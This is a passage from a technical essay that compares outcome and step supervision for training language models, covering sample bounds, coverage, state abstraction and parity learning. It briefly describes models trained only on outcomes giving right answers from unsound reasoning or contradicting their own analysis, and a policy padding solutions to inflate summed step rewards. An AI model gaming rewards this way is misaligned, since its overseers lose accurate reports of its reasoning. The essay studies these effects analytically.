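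Corollary 2 applies this to the policy π̂ that the offline algorithm returns. Let π* be the best policy under consideration, and let e be the largest error Theorem 1 allows for any policy under consideration. The best policy's true value J(π*) exceeds its fitted value Ĵ(π*) by at most e. The offline algorithm comes within some error ε_alg of the best fitted value, so Ĵ(π*) is at most Ĵ(π̂) + ε_alg. Finally, Ĵ(π̂) exceeds J(π̂) by at most e. Together these steps give

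J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_alg + 2e.

The conversion adds 2e to the error the algorithm would make on data with step rewards. The policy the algorithm will return is not known in advance, so e has to be calculated with the largest C_sa of all the policies under consideration.

To turn Theorem 1 into a number of trajectories, set the error to ε and solve for n:

n ≈ H³ × C_sa × log(K/δ) / ε².

For the ten-step game, with an error of 0.1 and a logarithm of 10 (about 1,100 candidate models and a 5% chance of failure), n is 1,000 × 2 × 10 / 0.01, or 2 million trajectories, ignoring constants. Replacing C_sa = 2 with C_traj = 1,024 would raise n to about 1 billion.

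That comparison exaggerates the gain for short problems. The older kind of argument multiplies the average squared error by C_traj directly and has no factor of H³, so its estimate is n ≈ C_traj × log(K/δ) / ε². For ten steps this gives about 1 million trajectories, half as many as Theorem 1 requires. From twelve steps onwards Theorem 1 requires fewer, and the gap soon becomes very large.

| Steps in the game | Estimate from C_sa and H³ | Estimate from C_traj alone |
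|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 2 million | 1 million |
| 20 | 16 million | 1 billion |
| 50 | 250 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

The constants left out so far also matter. The proof by Jia and colleagues multiplies H³ by 7,425, and the least-squares step adds a factor of 16. With both, the guarantee for the ten-step game requires roughly 240 billion trajectories, though a couple of dozen exact totals could settle the problem. The factor of 7,425 also moves the point at which the new bound overtakes the old one from 12 steps to 29. Jia and colleagues did not try to make these constants small, and a worst-case bound has to cover problems much harder than this game. The theorem is useful for understanding how the number of trajectories required grows with length, but nearly useless for deciding how many to collect.

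To argue that step labels have no large statistical advantage, Jia and colleagues also need a limit on how well a process learner can do, which they take from known results. Even with step labels, some problems require at least C_sa/ε² trajectories. Suppose a problem has a single step and two actions, with noisy rewards whose averages differ by ε. Distinguishing the actions takes about 1/ε² trials of each. If the reference policy takes one of them only once in every C_sa trajectories, collecting those trials requires about C_sa/ε² trajectories. Both kinds of learner therefore need more trajectories when coverage of states and actions is poor, and the remaining difference between them is a power of H.

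The remaining power of H can be large. In an appendix, Jia and colleagues adapt an offline algorithm called ARMOR, which normally uses step rewards, to use only totals. When totals can be as large as H, their bound for the adapted version requires H³ times as many trajectories as the original bound, a factor of 1,000 for ten steps. They suspect that a lemma in their proof causes the difference, but leave the question open. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) later put the unavoidable increase for additive outcomes at one extra factor of H.

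The adapted algorithm compensates by requiring the reference policy to cover only the best policy well, rather than every policy the learner might return. It keeps all the models of the environment that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, scores each policy by the least favourable of these models, and returns the policy with the highest score. A policy that the data cover poorly gets a low score because at least one of these models predicts a low reward for it. For total rewards between 0 and 1, the error still grows as H^(3/2).

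### Why errors cannot stay hidden

The least-squares fit makes errors in the total small on the reference policy's trajectories. The hard part of the proof is to show that they remain small when a different policy produces the trajectories. Write f(s, a) for the difference between the true and the fitted reward of a step, and f(τ) for the sum of these differences along a trajectory. Jia and colleagues prove what they call the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma:

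average of f(τ)² under π ≲ H³ × C_sa(π) × average of f(τ)² under the reference policy.

For the errors of single steps, a similar inequality with C_sa and no H³ follows almost immediately from the definition of coverage. Sums are harder because errors of opposite sign can cancel. A fitted model might overrate one step by 0.4 and underrate a later one by 0.4, which leaves the total correct. The cancellation in the table above was harmless because it occurred on every possible trajectory. A harmful cancellation would occur on the reference policy's trajectories but not on the target policy's.

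Suppose we try to build a harmful example in a two-step game, with errors of +0.4 for left and −0.4 for right at step 1, and the reverse at step 2. The errors cancel for left, left and for right, right, but add up to 0.8 for left, right and to −0.8 for right, left. They stay hidden only if the reference policy always repeats its first move. If the state records only the step number, the policy's second move cannot depend on its first, so it is guaranteed to repeat only if it makes the same move in every game. A reference policy that tossed a coin at each step would produce left, right or right, left half the time, and the least-squares fit would reject the model.

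Suppose instead that the state does record the first move. The reference policy can now repeat that move every time, which keeps the cancellation hidden. But it then never moves left and then right, so a target policy that does has infinite C_sa. The error remains only where the data don't cover the target's actions, and step labels would give a learner no information about those actions either.

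The general proof rests on the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state depends only on that state and not on how the policy reached it. In the bakery problem from the first section, let the state record only the latest figure. One route to "22 rolls left" computes 72 rolls and subtracts the 50 sold. Another converts the 50 rolls to four trays and 2 rolls, takes away the four trays to leave two trays, or 24 rolls, and then subtracts 2. Suppose the fitted rewards are 0.3 too high in total along the first route and 0.3 too low along the second. The rest of the solution cannot correct both errors, because that would take −0.3 after the first route and +0.3 after the second, and the policy continues from "22 rolls left" in the same way after either route. If the continuation adds an error c, the totals are off by c + 0.3 and c − 0.3. When both routes are equally common, the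 average squared error is at least 0.09 for any c, which is too large for a good fit.

So for any state s that the reference policy visits often, almost all routes to s must accumulate nearly the same error, g(s). Since the total error is close to zero, the error accumulated from s to the end must be close to −g(s). A step from s to another such state s′ must therefore have an error of about g(s′) − g(s).

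These differences cancel over the whole trajectory. If g is 0 at the start, 0.2 after one step, −0.1 after two and 0 at the end, the three step errors are about +0.2, −0.3 and +0.1, which add up to zero. The sum stays close to zero even if a new policy combines familiar steps in an order that the reference policy almost never produced, because each step starts from the value of g where the previous one ended. This is why the learner does not need to have seen a whole trajectory before, as long as its steps are familiar.

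The factor H³ × C_sa has two sources. Steps with large deviations from g(s′) − g(s) must be rare under the reference policy, and the target policy takes them at most C_sa times as often. Since each trajectory has H steps, this contributes H × C_sa. On the other steps, small deviations can accumulate over the trajectory, and squaring the total error contributes H². The proof never compares the probabilities of whole trajectories.

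It depends on several routes leading to the same state. When a language model's state contains the whole text so far, only one route leads to each state, so C_sa can become as large as C_traj.

The lemma also gives a bound for learning from preferences. Jia and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another rises smoothly with the difference between their total rewards. They choose the reward model that makes the recorded preferences most likely, and the bound still depends on C_sa instead of C_traj. If total rewards can be as large as V, the number of trajectories required is multiplied by V²e^(4V), which is about 55 for V = 1 and more than 10 billion for V = 5. They attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model and not to their proof. They prove a similar bound for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains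 a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. This bound requires deterministic transitions and a limit on how far the trained policy's probability for any trajectory may differ from the reference policy's. Jia and colleagues note that when DPO treats each token of a language model as an action, C_sa is essentially the same as C_traj, so the improvement applies mainly to settings such as robotics.

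### From a sample bound to a claim about algorithms

Theorem 1 and Corollary 2 show that a certain number of outcome-labelled trajectories is enough. They hold when the outcome is additive, the states have the Markov property, the reference policy covers the relevant states and actions, and the class of reward models contains the true one. The proof of Theorem 1 also assumes that every recorded outcome is exactly right, so it does not cover an answer key that accepts some faulty solutions.

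From this, Jia and colleagues infer that any difference researchers observe between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms. In the preprint's abstract, they qualify the observed gap with "if any", which is reasonable because Uesato and colleagues had found almost no gap in final-answer accuracy. In the conference proceedings, Jia and colleagues left "if any" out of the abstract, along with the qualification that the two kinds of supervision are equally difficult only up to polynomial factors in the horizon. They also apparently swapped the two terms in the lay summary on the conference website, where they describe process data as often easier to obtain and conclude that it can work as well as outcome data.

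The theorem allows a polynomial informational gap, which is enough to make one reward model better than another when the number of labels is fixed. A difference in performance therefore need not come from how the learner uses the labels. With about eleven labelled steps per solution, as in PRM800K, H³ is 1,331. Even if all the theorem's assumptions had held, the outcome reward model of Lightman and colleagues could have performed worse despite training on ten times as many solutions, with no fault in its algorithm. Supporting the algorithmic explanation would require showing that a better method closes the gap with the same outcome labels.

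Popular accounts have dropped the distinction between the theorem and the inference drawn from it. A digest of Jia and colleagues' work from the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions attributes the performance gap to algorithms, not data, without qualification. It also presents DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with outcome rewards, as an early confirmation of the theorem. The model's success is good evidence that outcome rewards can produce strong reasoning, but it isn't evidence about the theorem's bound, because nobody trained the same model with step rewards and compared how many trajectories each version needed.

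DeepSeek-R1 also learned from solutions that it wrote during training, whereas Jia and colleagues' guarantee requires all the outcome data to have been collected by an earlier policy. They state that a similar conversion for online data "is left for future work". An online learner can seek out informative trajectories, but it has to find the good ones itself, whereas the coverage assumption means that the dataset already contains them.

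## Do the theorem's assumptions hold for language models?

Jia and colleagues' polynomial bound is a theorem about abstract decision problems. To apply it to a language model, we have to decide what counts as a state, what a step reward measures, and whether the goal is a correct answer or sound reasoning.

### Every text is its own state

Theorem 1 is useful only when C_sa is small, which happens when many trajectories pass through the same states. For a language model, the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word share no states after that word.

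By the last step, the state and the action together spell out the whole solution, so P_π(s_H, a_H) = P_π(τ) for every policy. The largest ratio at the last step is therefore C_traj. Since C_sa can never exceed C_traj, the two must be equal:

C_sa(π) = C_traj(π).

Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of DPO, but it applies equally to Theorem 1, and to steps of any length.

In the ten-step game, the state recorded only the step number. If the state records all earlier moves, as it does for text, C_sa rises from 2 to 1,024. Theorem 1 then has no advantage over the older argument to offset its factor of H³, so its bound for text is weaker than the older one.

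This directly supports neither side. In the worst case, a process learner also needs a number of trajectories proportional to C_sa, so the two requirements still match up to a power of H. But the match means little when both numbers are astronomically large. If the target policy always writes the same 500-token solution and the reference policy gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.9, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that solution is about 8 × 10²².

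Worst-case problems also let a learner carry almost nothing over from one solution to another. A real reward model that has learned to spot false subtractions can spot them in solutions it has never seen, and may need far fewer step labels than C_sa suggests. Theorem 1 puts no useful limit on how many outcome labels the model would need to learn the same skill. Emadi says the theorem does not cover his model of long reasoning chains because coverage grows exponentially.

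### Coverage in practice

The enormous ratio above comes from a target policy that always produces one exact wording, which training rarely requires. Suppose instead that the reference policy solves a problem 5% of the time, and the target produces only correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as the reference. Each correct solution is then 20 times as likely under the target as under the reference, so C_traj is 20 whether the solutions have 50 tokens or 5,000. For any such target, C_traj is one divided by the reference policy's success rate.

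*The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses a related measure, the probability that a pretrained model assigns to high-quality responses. According to its analysis, good coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for post-training and best-of-N selection to succeed, and ordinary next-token training tends to produce it. Coverage may therefore be tolerable on problems the model sometimes solves but very poor on those it almost never solves.

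With best-of-N selection, C_traj is at most N, regardless of the solution's length or which reward model is used. This is because the system can submit a solution only if it appears among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance of drawing it once. In the main test by Lightman and colleagues, N was 1,860. Their ORM was trained on random samples from the same generator, so exponentially poor coverage cannot explain why it did worse than the PRM. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because repeated updates can move the policy far from the one that produced the data.

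### Merging states by meaning

Two sentences that state the same result in different words could count as one state. If researchers merged texts this way, many solutions would pass through each state, and C_sa could become small again. Yuan and Xie (2026) pursue this idea in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*. Xie also coauthored the paper with the polynomial bound.

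Their theory concerns a policy that improves over several rounds in a deterministic environment. When the policy's input is the whole history, the bound on its shortfall contains a coverage ratio for histories, which can grow exponentially with H. When a separate model works out the current state and passes only that to the policy, the bound instead contains the ratio for states and actions, plus an extra term, 2H³ε_P, where ε_P is the chance that the separate model predicts the next state wrongly. For 50 steps and a maximum total reward of 50, this term is below 1 only if the model makes fewer than four wrong predictions in a million.

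Yuan and Xie tested the approach on Sudoku, Sokoban (a box-pushing game) and Futoshiki (a number puzzle with inequality signs). They trained two small language models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. The policy received one of three inputs: the starting board and all moves so far, the current board alone, or the full history of boards and moves. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that solved the puzzle.

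| Model | What the policy sees | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Starting board and moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | All boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Starting board and moves | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | All boards and moves | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Current board only | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |

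All these policies learned from outcome labels, so the large differences come from how the researchers represented the problem. Some policies went from solving almost no puzzles to solving most of them without any step labels.

The researchers also ran a version with ideal step rewards, in which an algorithm supplied the true advantage of every move under optimal play. Policies that saw only the starting board and the moves still did worse than those that saw the current board. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B solved 28.9% of puzzles from the moves and 83.4% from the current board. On Futoshiki, Qwen3-4B solved 54.8% and 64.8%, respectively. These runs skipped initial imitation training, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, but they fit the conclusion that leaving states unmerged hurts performance under both kinds of supervision.

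Puzzles are a favourable case because the current state is known. Yuan and Xie also made the models output moves without written reasoning, since a model that reasons in writing often tracks the board itself. Ordinary reasoning models may therefore already do some of this merging themselves. For mathematics, Yuan and Xie propose a state consisting of the lemmas and intermediate results established so far, but they do not test it in their experiments.

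*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) offers some evidence from less tidy tasks. It describes a search for short programs that summarise an agent's history in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two simulated environments that agents explore through text. The summaries often preserved the agent's performance while greatly shortening its input, though the amount of shortening varied considerably between families of tasks. However, a summary can be good enough to act on without satisfying Theorem 1, which also requires that the step reward and the next state depend on nothing the summary leaves out.

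Merging states improves coverage but can weaken the link between an early step and the final label, a drawback that Emadi analyses. Suppose the merged state records only whether a solution is on track, and each later step has a 10% chance of changing that status. By his measure, at most (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 64% of the statistical difference between a good and a bad early step survives each later step, so at most about 1% remains after ten steps. With unmerged text, different beginnings never lead to the same state, and his bound implies no such decay.

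It is less clear how much this hurts an outcome learner. Emadi's bound covers tests that use only final labels, while a learner that also uses the text can judge an early step by the states it leads to. And if later steps have almost erased a step's effect on the result, misjudging that step does little harm if only the result matters.

### Coverage of the errors a model can make

C_sa and C_traj allow for a reward model that is badly wrong on one trajectory and right on all similar ones, but many reward models cannot make such an isolated error. Ren and Xie mention that coverage can be measured against only the functions in the learner's class, though they keep the classical ratio for simplicity.

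The ten-step game shows how much this can matter. Write xₕ = 1 for a move to the left at step h and xₕ = −1 for a move to the right, and suppose every possible error of the reward model has the form

f(τ) = c + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀.

When the reference policy chooses each move by a fair coin toss, the cross terms average to zero, so the average of f(τ)² is c² + w₁² + … + w₁₀². For any single list of moves, f(τ)² is at most 11 times this sum, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The relevant coverage is therefore 11, although C_traj is 1,024, and each extra step adds 1 to the relevant coverage instead of doubling it. This holds whether or not the state records the whole history.

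This reply could preserve a polynomial bound for outcome labels even when each text is a separate state. It requires a reward model whose errors on familiar solutions indicate its errors on unfamiliar ones. For a large neural network, the corresponding coefficient depends on how the network generalises and has no simple formula.

### Two meanings of "step reward"

In Theorem 1, step rewards add up to the final score. Lightman and colleagues' labels record whether each step is correct, so they add up to the number of correct steps, which is a poor measure of whether a proof is correct. As Emadi points out, a 100-step solution whose steps are each 99% reliable has 99 correct steps on average but only a 37% chance of containing no error.

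A policy that maximised this sum could also add useless steps. Twenty true but irrelevant statements followed by a wrong answer would score higher than a correct four-step solution to the bakery problem. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition for avoiding such conflicts: every action with the highest expected total of step rewards must also be best for the final outcome. The condition fails if two actions tie for the highest total and one leads to a worse outcome.

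Reinforcement learning for reasoning often gives the whole reward at the end, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the theorem's notation, r₁ to r_{H−1} are then zero and r_H equals R. For rewards, the process dataset has the zeros followed by R, and the outcome dataset has only R. Anyone who knows that the earlier rewards are always zero can convert either dataset into the other, so the two hold the same information and their equivalence is trivial. This is an inference from Jia and colleagues' definitions, not a result they state. Neither dataset contains human judgements of the steps, so the theorem does not cover what those judgements would add.

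Another way to make first-error labels additive is to give the first incorrect step a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0. The bakery solution then receives 0, −1, 0, 0, for a total of −1, while a solution without errors totals 0. The total equals the all-success outcome minus 1, and the step rewards contain the same information as the first-error label.

But the penalty at a step depends on whether an earlier step was already wrong, so the state has to record this. The full text records it implicitly, but using the full text as the state makes coverage exponential again. A compact state could record it in a single bit, but a learner that could see that bit would already have the first-error label. This fits Ren and Xie's finding that all-success outcomes can require on the order of 2^H trajectories even when C_sa is small. The mismatch over step rewards therefore supports the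 case for step labels, at least when one error spoils the whole solution.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Everything so far has treated the final result as the goal. If the goal is sound reasoning, final-answer labels have a limit that more data cannot remove. One grader might accept the reasoning in a bakery solution where two errors cancel to give 33 dollars, while another rejects it. The solution is labeled correct either way because its final answer matches the answer key. A dataset of solutions and final-answer labels would be identical whichever grader was right, so no learner could use it to decide between them, however much computation it used.

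A learner trained only on outcome labels may still guess correctly which steps are sound, because right answers often come from sound reasoning. Uesato and colleagues' ORM agreed with human step labels more often than with the outcome labels it was trained on. That agreement depended on how the model happened to generalise, because the outcome labels would have fitted other standards of reasoning equally well.

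In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's answers and reasoning can diverge. They chose chess because an engine can check claims about a position. They first trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to imitate 10,000 synthetic analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis compared three candidate moves and gave each move's win rate and likely continuation, based on the engine Stockfish.

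The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on data from 50,000 chess puzzles. In the outcome-only version, the reward depended on the final move and the answer's format. The other version added rewards for claims in the analysis that matched the rules or the engine, and gave more weight to the kinds of claim the model most often got wrong.

In the table, accuracy is the share of positions in which the model found the best move. Win-rate error is the average difference between the model's stated win rates and the engine's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency is the share of positions in which the model chose the move its own analysis rated highest.

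| Model | Training | Accuracy | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then outcome rewards | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then outcome and step rewards | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then outcome rewards | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
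| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then outcome and step rewards | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Step rewards improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the outcome reward was almost as good for choosing moves. But the reasoning was very different without step rewards. After outcome-only training, the Llama-based model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions.

The outcome reward carried more information than a right-or-wrong label, because a separate network scored each move by its estimated chance of winning. Training with step rewards also rewarded some of the qualities that the evaluation measured, such as accurate win rates, so large gains on those measures were to be expected. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues had three language models rate the reasoning on a five-point scale. At nearly equal accuracy, Qwen3-8B averaged 3.42 with step rewards and 2.58 with outcome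 rewards alone. The outcome-only model in that test had not gone through the imitation stage, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the step rewards.

The researchers repeated the main comparison on grade-school mathematics, with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. After the imitation stage, outcome rewards raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of solutions whose final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. With step rewards added, accuracy was 76.3% and this share was 88.9%. According to the abstract, outcome-only training also degrades the arithmetic in individual steps, but the reported share of correct calculations rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%. With step rewards it reached 90.5%.

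The problem looks smaller in more capable models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (about one in six) contained a false step. In 8 of these, the model made the error while exploring or later repaired it. In another 7, the error concerned a side claim, and in 7 more it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not change the requested result. Only the remaining 2 lacked a valid argument for the answer.

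In one of those two, the model wrongly claimed that certain eigenvalues in a physics problem came in identical pairs. The two values were about 11.79 and 11.85, but the question asked how many eigenvalues lay below 14, so the count was still right. Such errors are hard even for experts to locate. The lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases, so the one-in-six figure is uncertain. The figure also depends on a strict standard that counts any false claim, even one corrected later in the solution.

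Errors of this kind are probably more common when a question is too hard for the model. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, found that spurious reasoning with a right answer was more likely on questions the model effectively could not solve. Multiple-choice questions make lucky guesses easy, but guessing also occurs in mathematics. In the annotated olympiad solutions of *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), logical fallacies and guesses made up most of the primary errors in flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes an outcome-trained model that sometimes wrote several confused steps and then produced the correct expression without deriving it.

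### Realizability and fixed data

Theorem 1 assumes realizability, which means the class of reward models contains the true reward. The least-squares fit can then approach the true reward as the data grow. If the class doesn't contain the true reward, the fit approaches the closest model in the class, and some error remains no matter how many trajectories the learner receives.

For text, the class only has to contain some step rewards with the right totals, and these need not match human judgements of each step. A model that gives zero until the end and then correctly classifies the answer as right or wrong would be enough. On a hard problem, though, recognising a right answer without an answer key can be as difficult as solving the problem. A network might be able to check individual steps and still be unable to predict the final label. Step labels would then have an advantage that more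 outcome labels could not remove, although a more capable network might remove it.

Poor coverage magnifies the effect of such imperfections. Ren and Xie's bound for additive outcomes includes the term √(H × C_sa × ε_F), where ε_F measures how far the learner's value functions are from satisfying the required equations. For ten steps and ε_F = 0.0001, this term is 0.04 when C_sa is 2 and about 1 when C_sa is 1,024, out of a possible total reward of 10. More data does not reduce this term. Even this bound requires the true step reward to be in the class.

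A larger class is more likely to contain the true reward, but it raises the log K term in Theorem 1. If we count every setting of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, log K is about 11 billion, using the natural logarithm. The guarantee would then require more trajectories than any developer could collect. Neural networks often learn from far less data than such counts suggest, so this requirement shows a weakness in the bound and isn't evidence against outcome labels.

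The assumption of a fixed dataset usually fails in current reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new solutions throughout training and these are graded against an answer key. This helps outcome supervision because the learner does not have to predict the rewards of unfamiliar solutions from old data, which was the hard part of the proof.

The learner must first find successful solutions. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a GRPO group of 16 solutions contains a success about 1.6% of the time. In the other groups, every solution receives the same reward, so comparing them provides no learning signal. Step labels could still distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one. Chen and colleagues' conclusion about learners that gather their own data is therefore more relevant here than Theorem 1: outcome rewards suffice in a broad class of problems but require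 exponentially more samples than step rewards in certain others.

### Consequences for the algorithmic explanation

Every text is its own state, so Theorem 1 gives little support to the claim that gaps between step and outcome labels are algorithmic, though it doesn't refute the claim. Yuan and Xie's puzzle experiments are better evidence for it, because changing the representation turned near-total failure into success with the same outcome labels. For best-of-N selection, where coverage has a firm limit, an algorithmic gap remains quite plausible, alongside a polynomial informational gap.

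The meaning of the step reward matters more. When training rewards only the final answer, the theorem compares two versions of the same information, so it cannot explain why human step labels helped. When success requires every step to be correct, outcome labels can carry so much less information that learning requires exponentially more of them. When realizability fails, the gap is closer to algorithmic, because a better model could close it with the same labels. The claim needs separate evidence for policies that learn from their own new solutions.

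If developers want sound reasoning as well as right answers, part of the gap is informational by definition, and no improvement in training can guarantee removing it. The chess and physics results differ widely in how large that part is in practice.

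## Can sufficient data still be too hard to learn from?

The theorem by Jia and colleagues assumes a least-squares learner with unlimited computing power, so it cannot rule out a computational gap between process and outcome supervision. The class of candidate reward models affects the bound only through the logarithm of its size, which is about 41 for 10¹⁸ candidates, but a learner that had to test them one at a time might never finish.

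### A label that determines the answer but hides it

The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of d bits, each set by a fair coin toss. The label is 1 if a fixed, hidden set of k positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner must identify those positions from the inputs and labels.

With d = 64 and k = 32, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of positions. Any wrong set gives the true label for exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 70 examples, the chance that any wrong set remains is below 0.2%. In general, the number of examples needed is of order k log d, because there are fewer than d^k ways to choose k positions from d.

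Finding the surviving set is much harder. Testing every set at a billion per second would take about 58 years. The learner also can't improve a guess gradually, because a guess with 31 of the 32 positions right predicts the label correctly half the time, the same as a guess with none right.

Now suppose each example also lists the running parity: the parity of the first hidden position, then of the first two, and so on up to all 32. The first value equals the bit in the first hidden position, so the learner only has to find which of the 64 columns of bits matches it. Each later hidden bit is 1 if the running parity changes at that step and 0 if it doesn't, so the learner can find its position with the same search.

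| Labels on each example | Examples needed (under 0.2% ambiguity) | Candidates to test |
|---|---|---|
| Final parity only | 70 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Running parity | 20 | 2,048 |

Step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of 3.5 and the number of candidates to search by a factor of almost 10¹⁵. Their informational advantage is therefore small, and nearly all of their benefit comes from the smaller search.

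However, an outcome learner can avoid this search. Parity is a system of linear equations modulo 2, with one unknown per position. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for such systems, solves it with about d examples and d³ operations, or roughly 262,000 operations for 64 bits. A gap between step and outcome labels on this task is therefore algorithmic.

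Wrong labels make the problem harder. If 10% of the final labels are wrong, the learner can draw batches of 64 examples until it gets one without errors. About one batch in 850 is error-free. With 1,000 bits and batches of 1,000 examples, fewer than one batch in 10⁴⁵ is error-free. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the general problem. Running-parity labels with the same error rate would still be easy to use, because the right column would match about 82% of the time and every wrong column about half the time.

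### Why gradient training fails on parity

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the average error and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The gradient can guide the network to the hidden positions only if it depends on which positions are hidden. Kim and Suzuki start from an earlier bound on this dependence:

variance of the gradient across the possible hidden sets ≤ F² / N,

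where N is the number of possible sets and F limits the size of the model's own gradients. With N = 1.8 × 10¹⁸, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden set is typically less than a billionth of F. By comparison, an average over 100,000 random examples has chance fluctuations of about 0.3%, which are millions of times larger.

That bound concerns the average over all possible inputs. Kim and Suzuki extend the hardness result to finite datasets, assuming that the model processes each example separately and that the learner receives each gradient with a small error, which an adversary may choose. With exponentially many examples, an algorithm that requests only polynomially many gradients does almost no better than a constant guess.

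The guarantee is much weaker with polynomially many examples. Kim and Suzuki's comparison with step labels requires somewhat more than d¹¹ examples, and even then the proven minimum number of gradient requests is only a small power of d. For 64 bits, d¹¹ is about 7 × 10¹⁹, more than the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. The theorem describes how difficulty grows with d and can't explain a failure at this size. Kim and Suzuki also cite work showing that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can solve parity in polynomial time, so the hardness comes from averaged, imprecise gradients rather than from neural networks themselves.

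Kim and Suzuki prove that a small transformer trained with step labels can learn parity in a single gradient update, using slightly more than d² examples. They arrange the problem as a tree that combines the hidden bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. For 32 hidden bits, this takes 31 steps. During training, the model receives the true results of earlier steps instead of its own (teacher forcing). The two correct inputs to a step determine its result, so they stand out in the gradient, while the effects of irrelevant bits average out.

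The model's design helps a lot, because one of its layers already computes the parity of two bits. Training only has to find which two positions each step combines.

Kim and Suzuki also trained four versions of the model on 100,000 examples with d = 64 and k = 32:

- A version trained only on the final label worked through 31 steps of its own but never did better than guessing.
- A version with step labels and teacher forcing solved the task.
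- A version with step labels but no teacher forcing made fewer errors on the steps, but its final answers stayed at chance and training became unstable.
- A version that also blanked out later steps until the earlier ones carried useful information solved the task level by level.

The outcome-trained version had more than 1,400 times as many examples as needed to determine the hidden set. Gaussian elimination would almost certainly have found the set from the first hundred examples. The problem was the training method, so more outcome labels would not have addressed it. Step labels alone were not enough either, since the third version's early errors spoiled its later steps.

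*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) had already proved a similar result for a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time. The network learns the parity of d/2 hidden bits from a polynomial number of examples and updates when it trains on the true intermediate parities. At test time it uses its own earlier results instead, but the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates when given true inputs. With 31 steps, an error rate of 0.03% per step keeps the final error below 1%.

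### Tasks that defeat every efficient method

Since Gaussian elimination solves parity, showing a computational gap requires a harder task. Wies and colleagues generalise their positive result to every function computable in polynomial time, provided that the training data contain enough intermediate results, each depending on only a fixed number of earlier ones. Under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time algorithm, gradient-based or not, to learn from final labels alone. The algorithm's error rate stays close to one half.

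*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) proves this kind of gap for a rule closer to how a language model writes. The rule generates T tokens one at a time, each from the text before it, and the last token is the answer. One learner sees all T tokens in training and the other sees only the last, but both are judged only on the last token.

In the main example, the tokens are bits, and the rule writes 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. A learner given the whole chain can treat every token as a separate example of this rule and efficiently find suitable weights by linear programming. A learner given only the last bit has enough information after on the order of d² examples, however long the chain is. But if a common assumption about threshold circuits holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can use that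 information to beat guessing by a fixed margin.

Threshold circuits are networks of simple units that each compare a weighted sum with a threshold. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can learn every threshold circuit of a certain fixed depth from its inputs and outputs. This assumption would follow from the security of RSA encryption, among other things. Joshi and colleagues show that applying their rule repeatedly can reproduce the output of any of these circuits, so an algorithm that efficiently learned the rule from outcomes could also learn the circuits.

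This is a full computational gap, but the proof concerns the worst case, and the hard cases are artificial. For example, the construction allows up to 3,168 weights for imitating a circuit of size 10 and depth 2 with 10 inputs. The theorem does not indicate that school mathematics or programming contains such cases.

### Gaps in the number of examples

Joshi and colleagues also compare how many examples the two learners need when computing is free. For a finite class of N rules, the same guarantee covers both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε after

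(2/ε) × (log N + log(1/δ))

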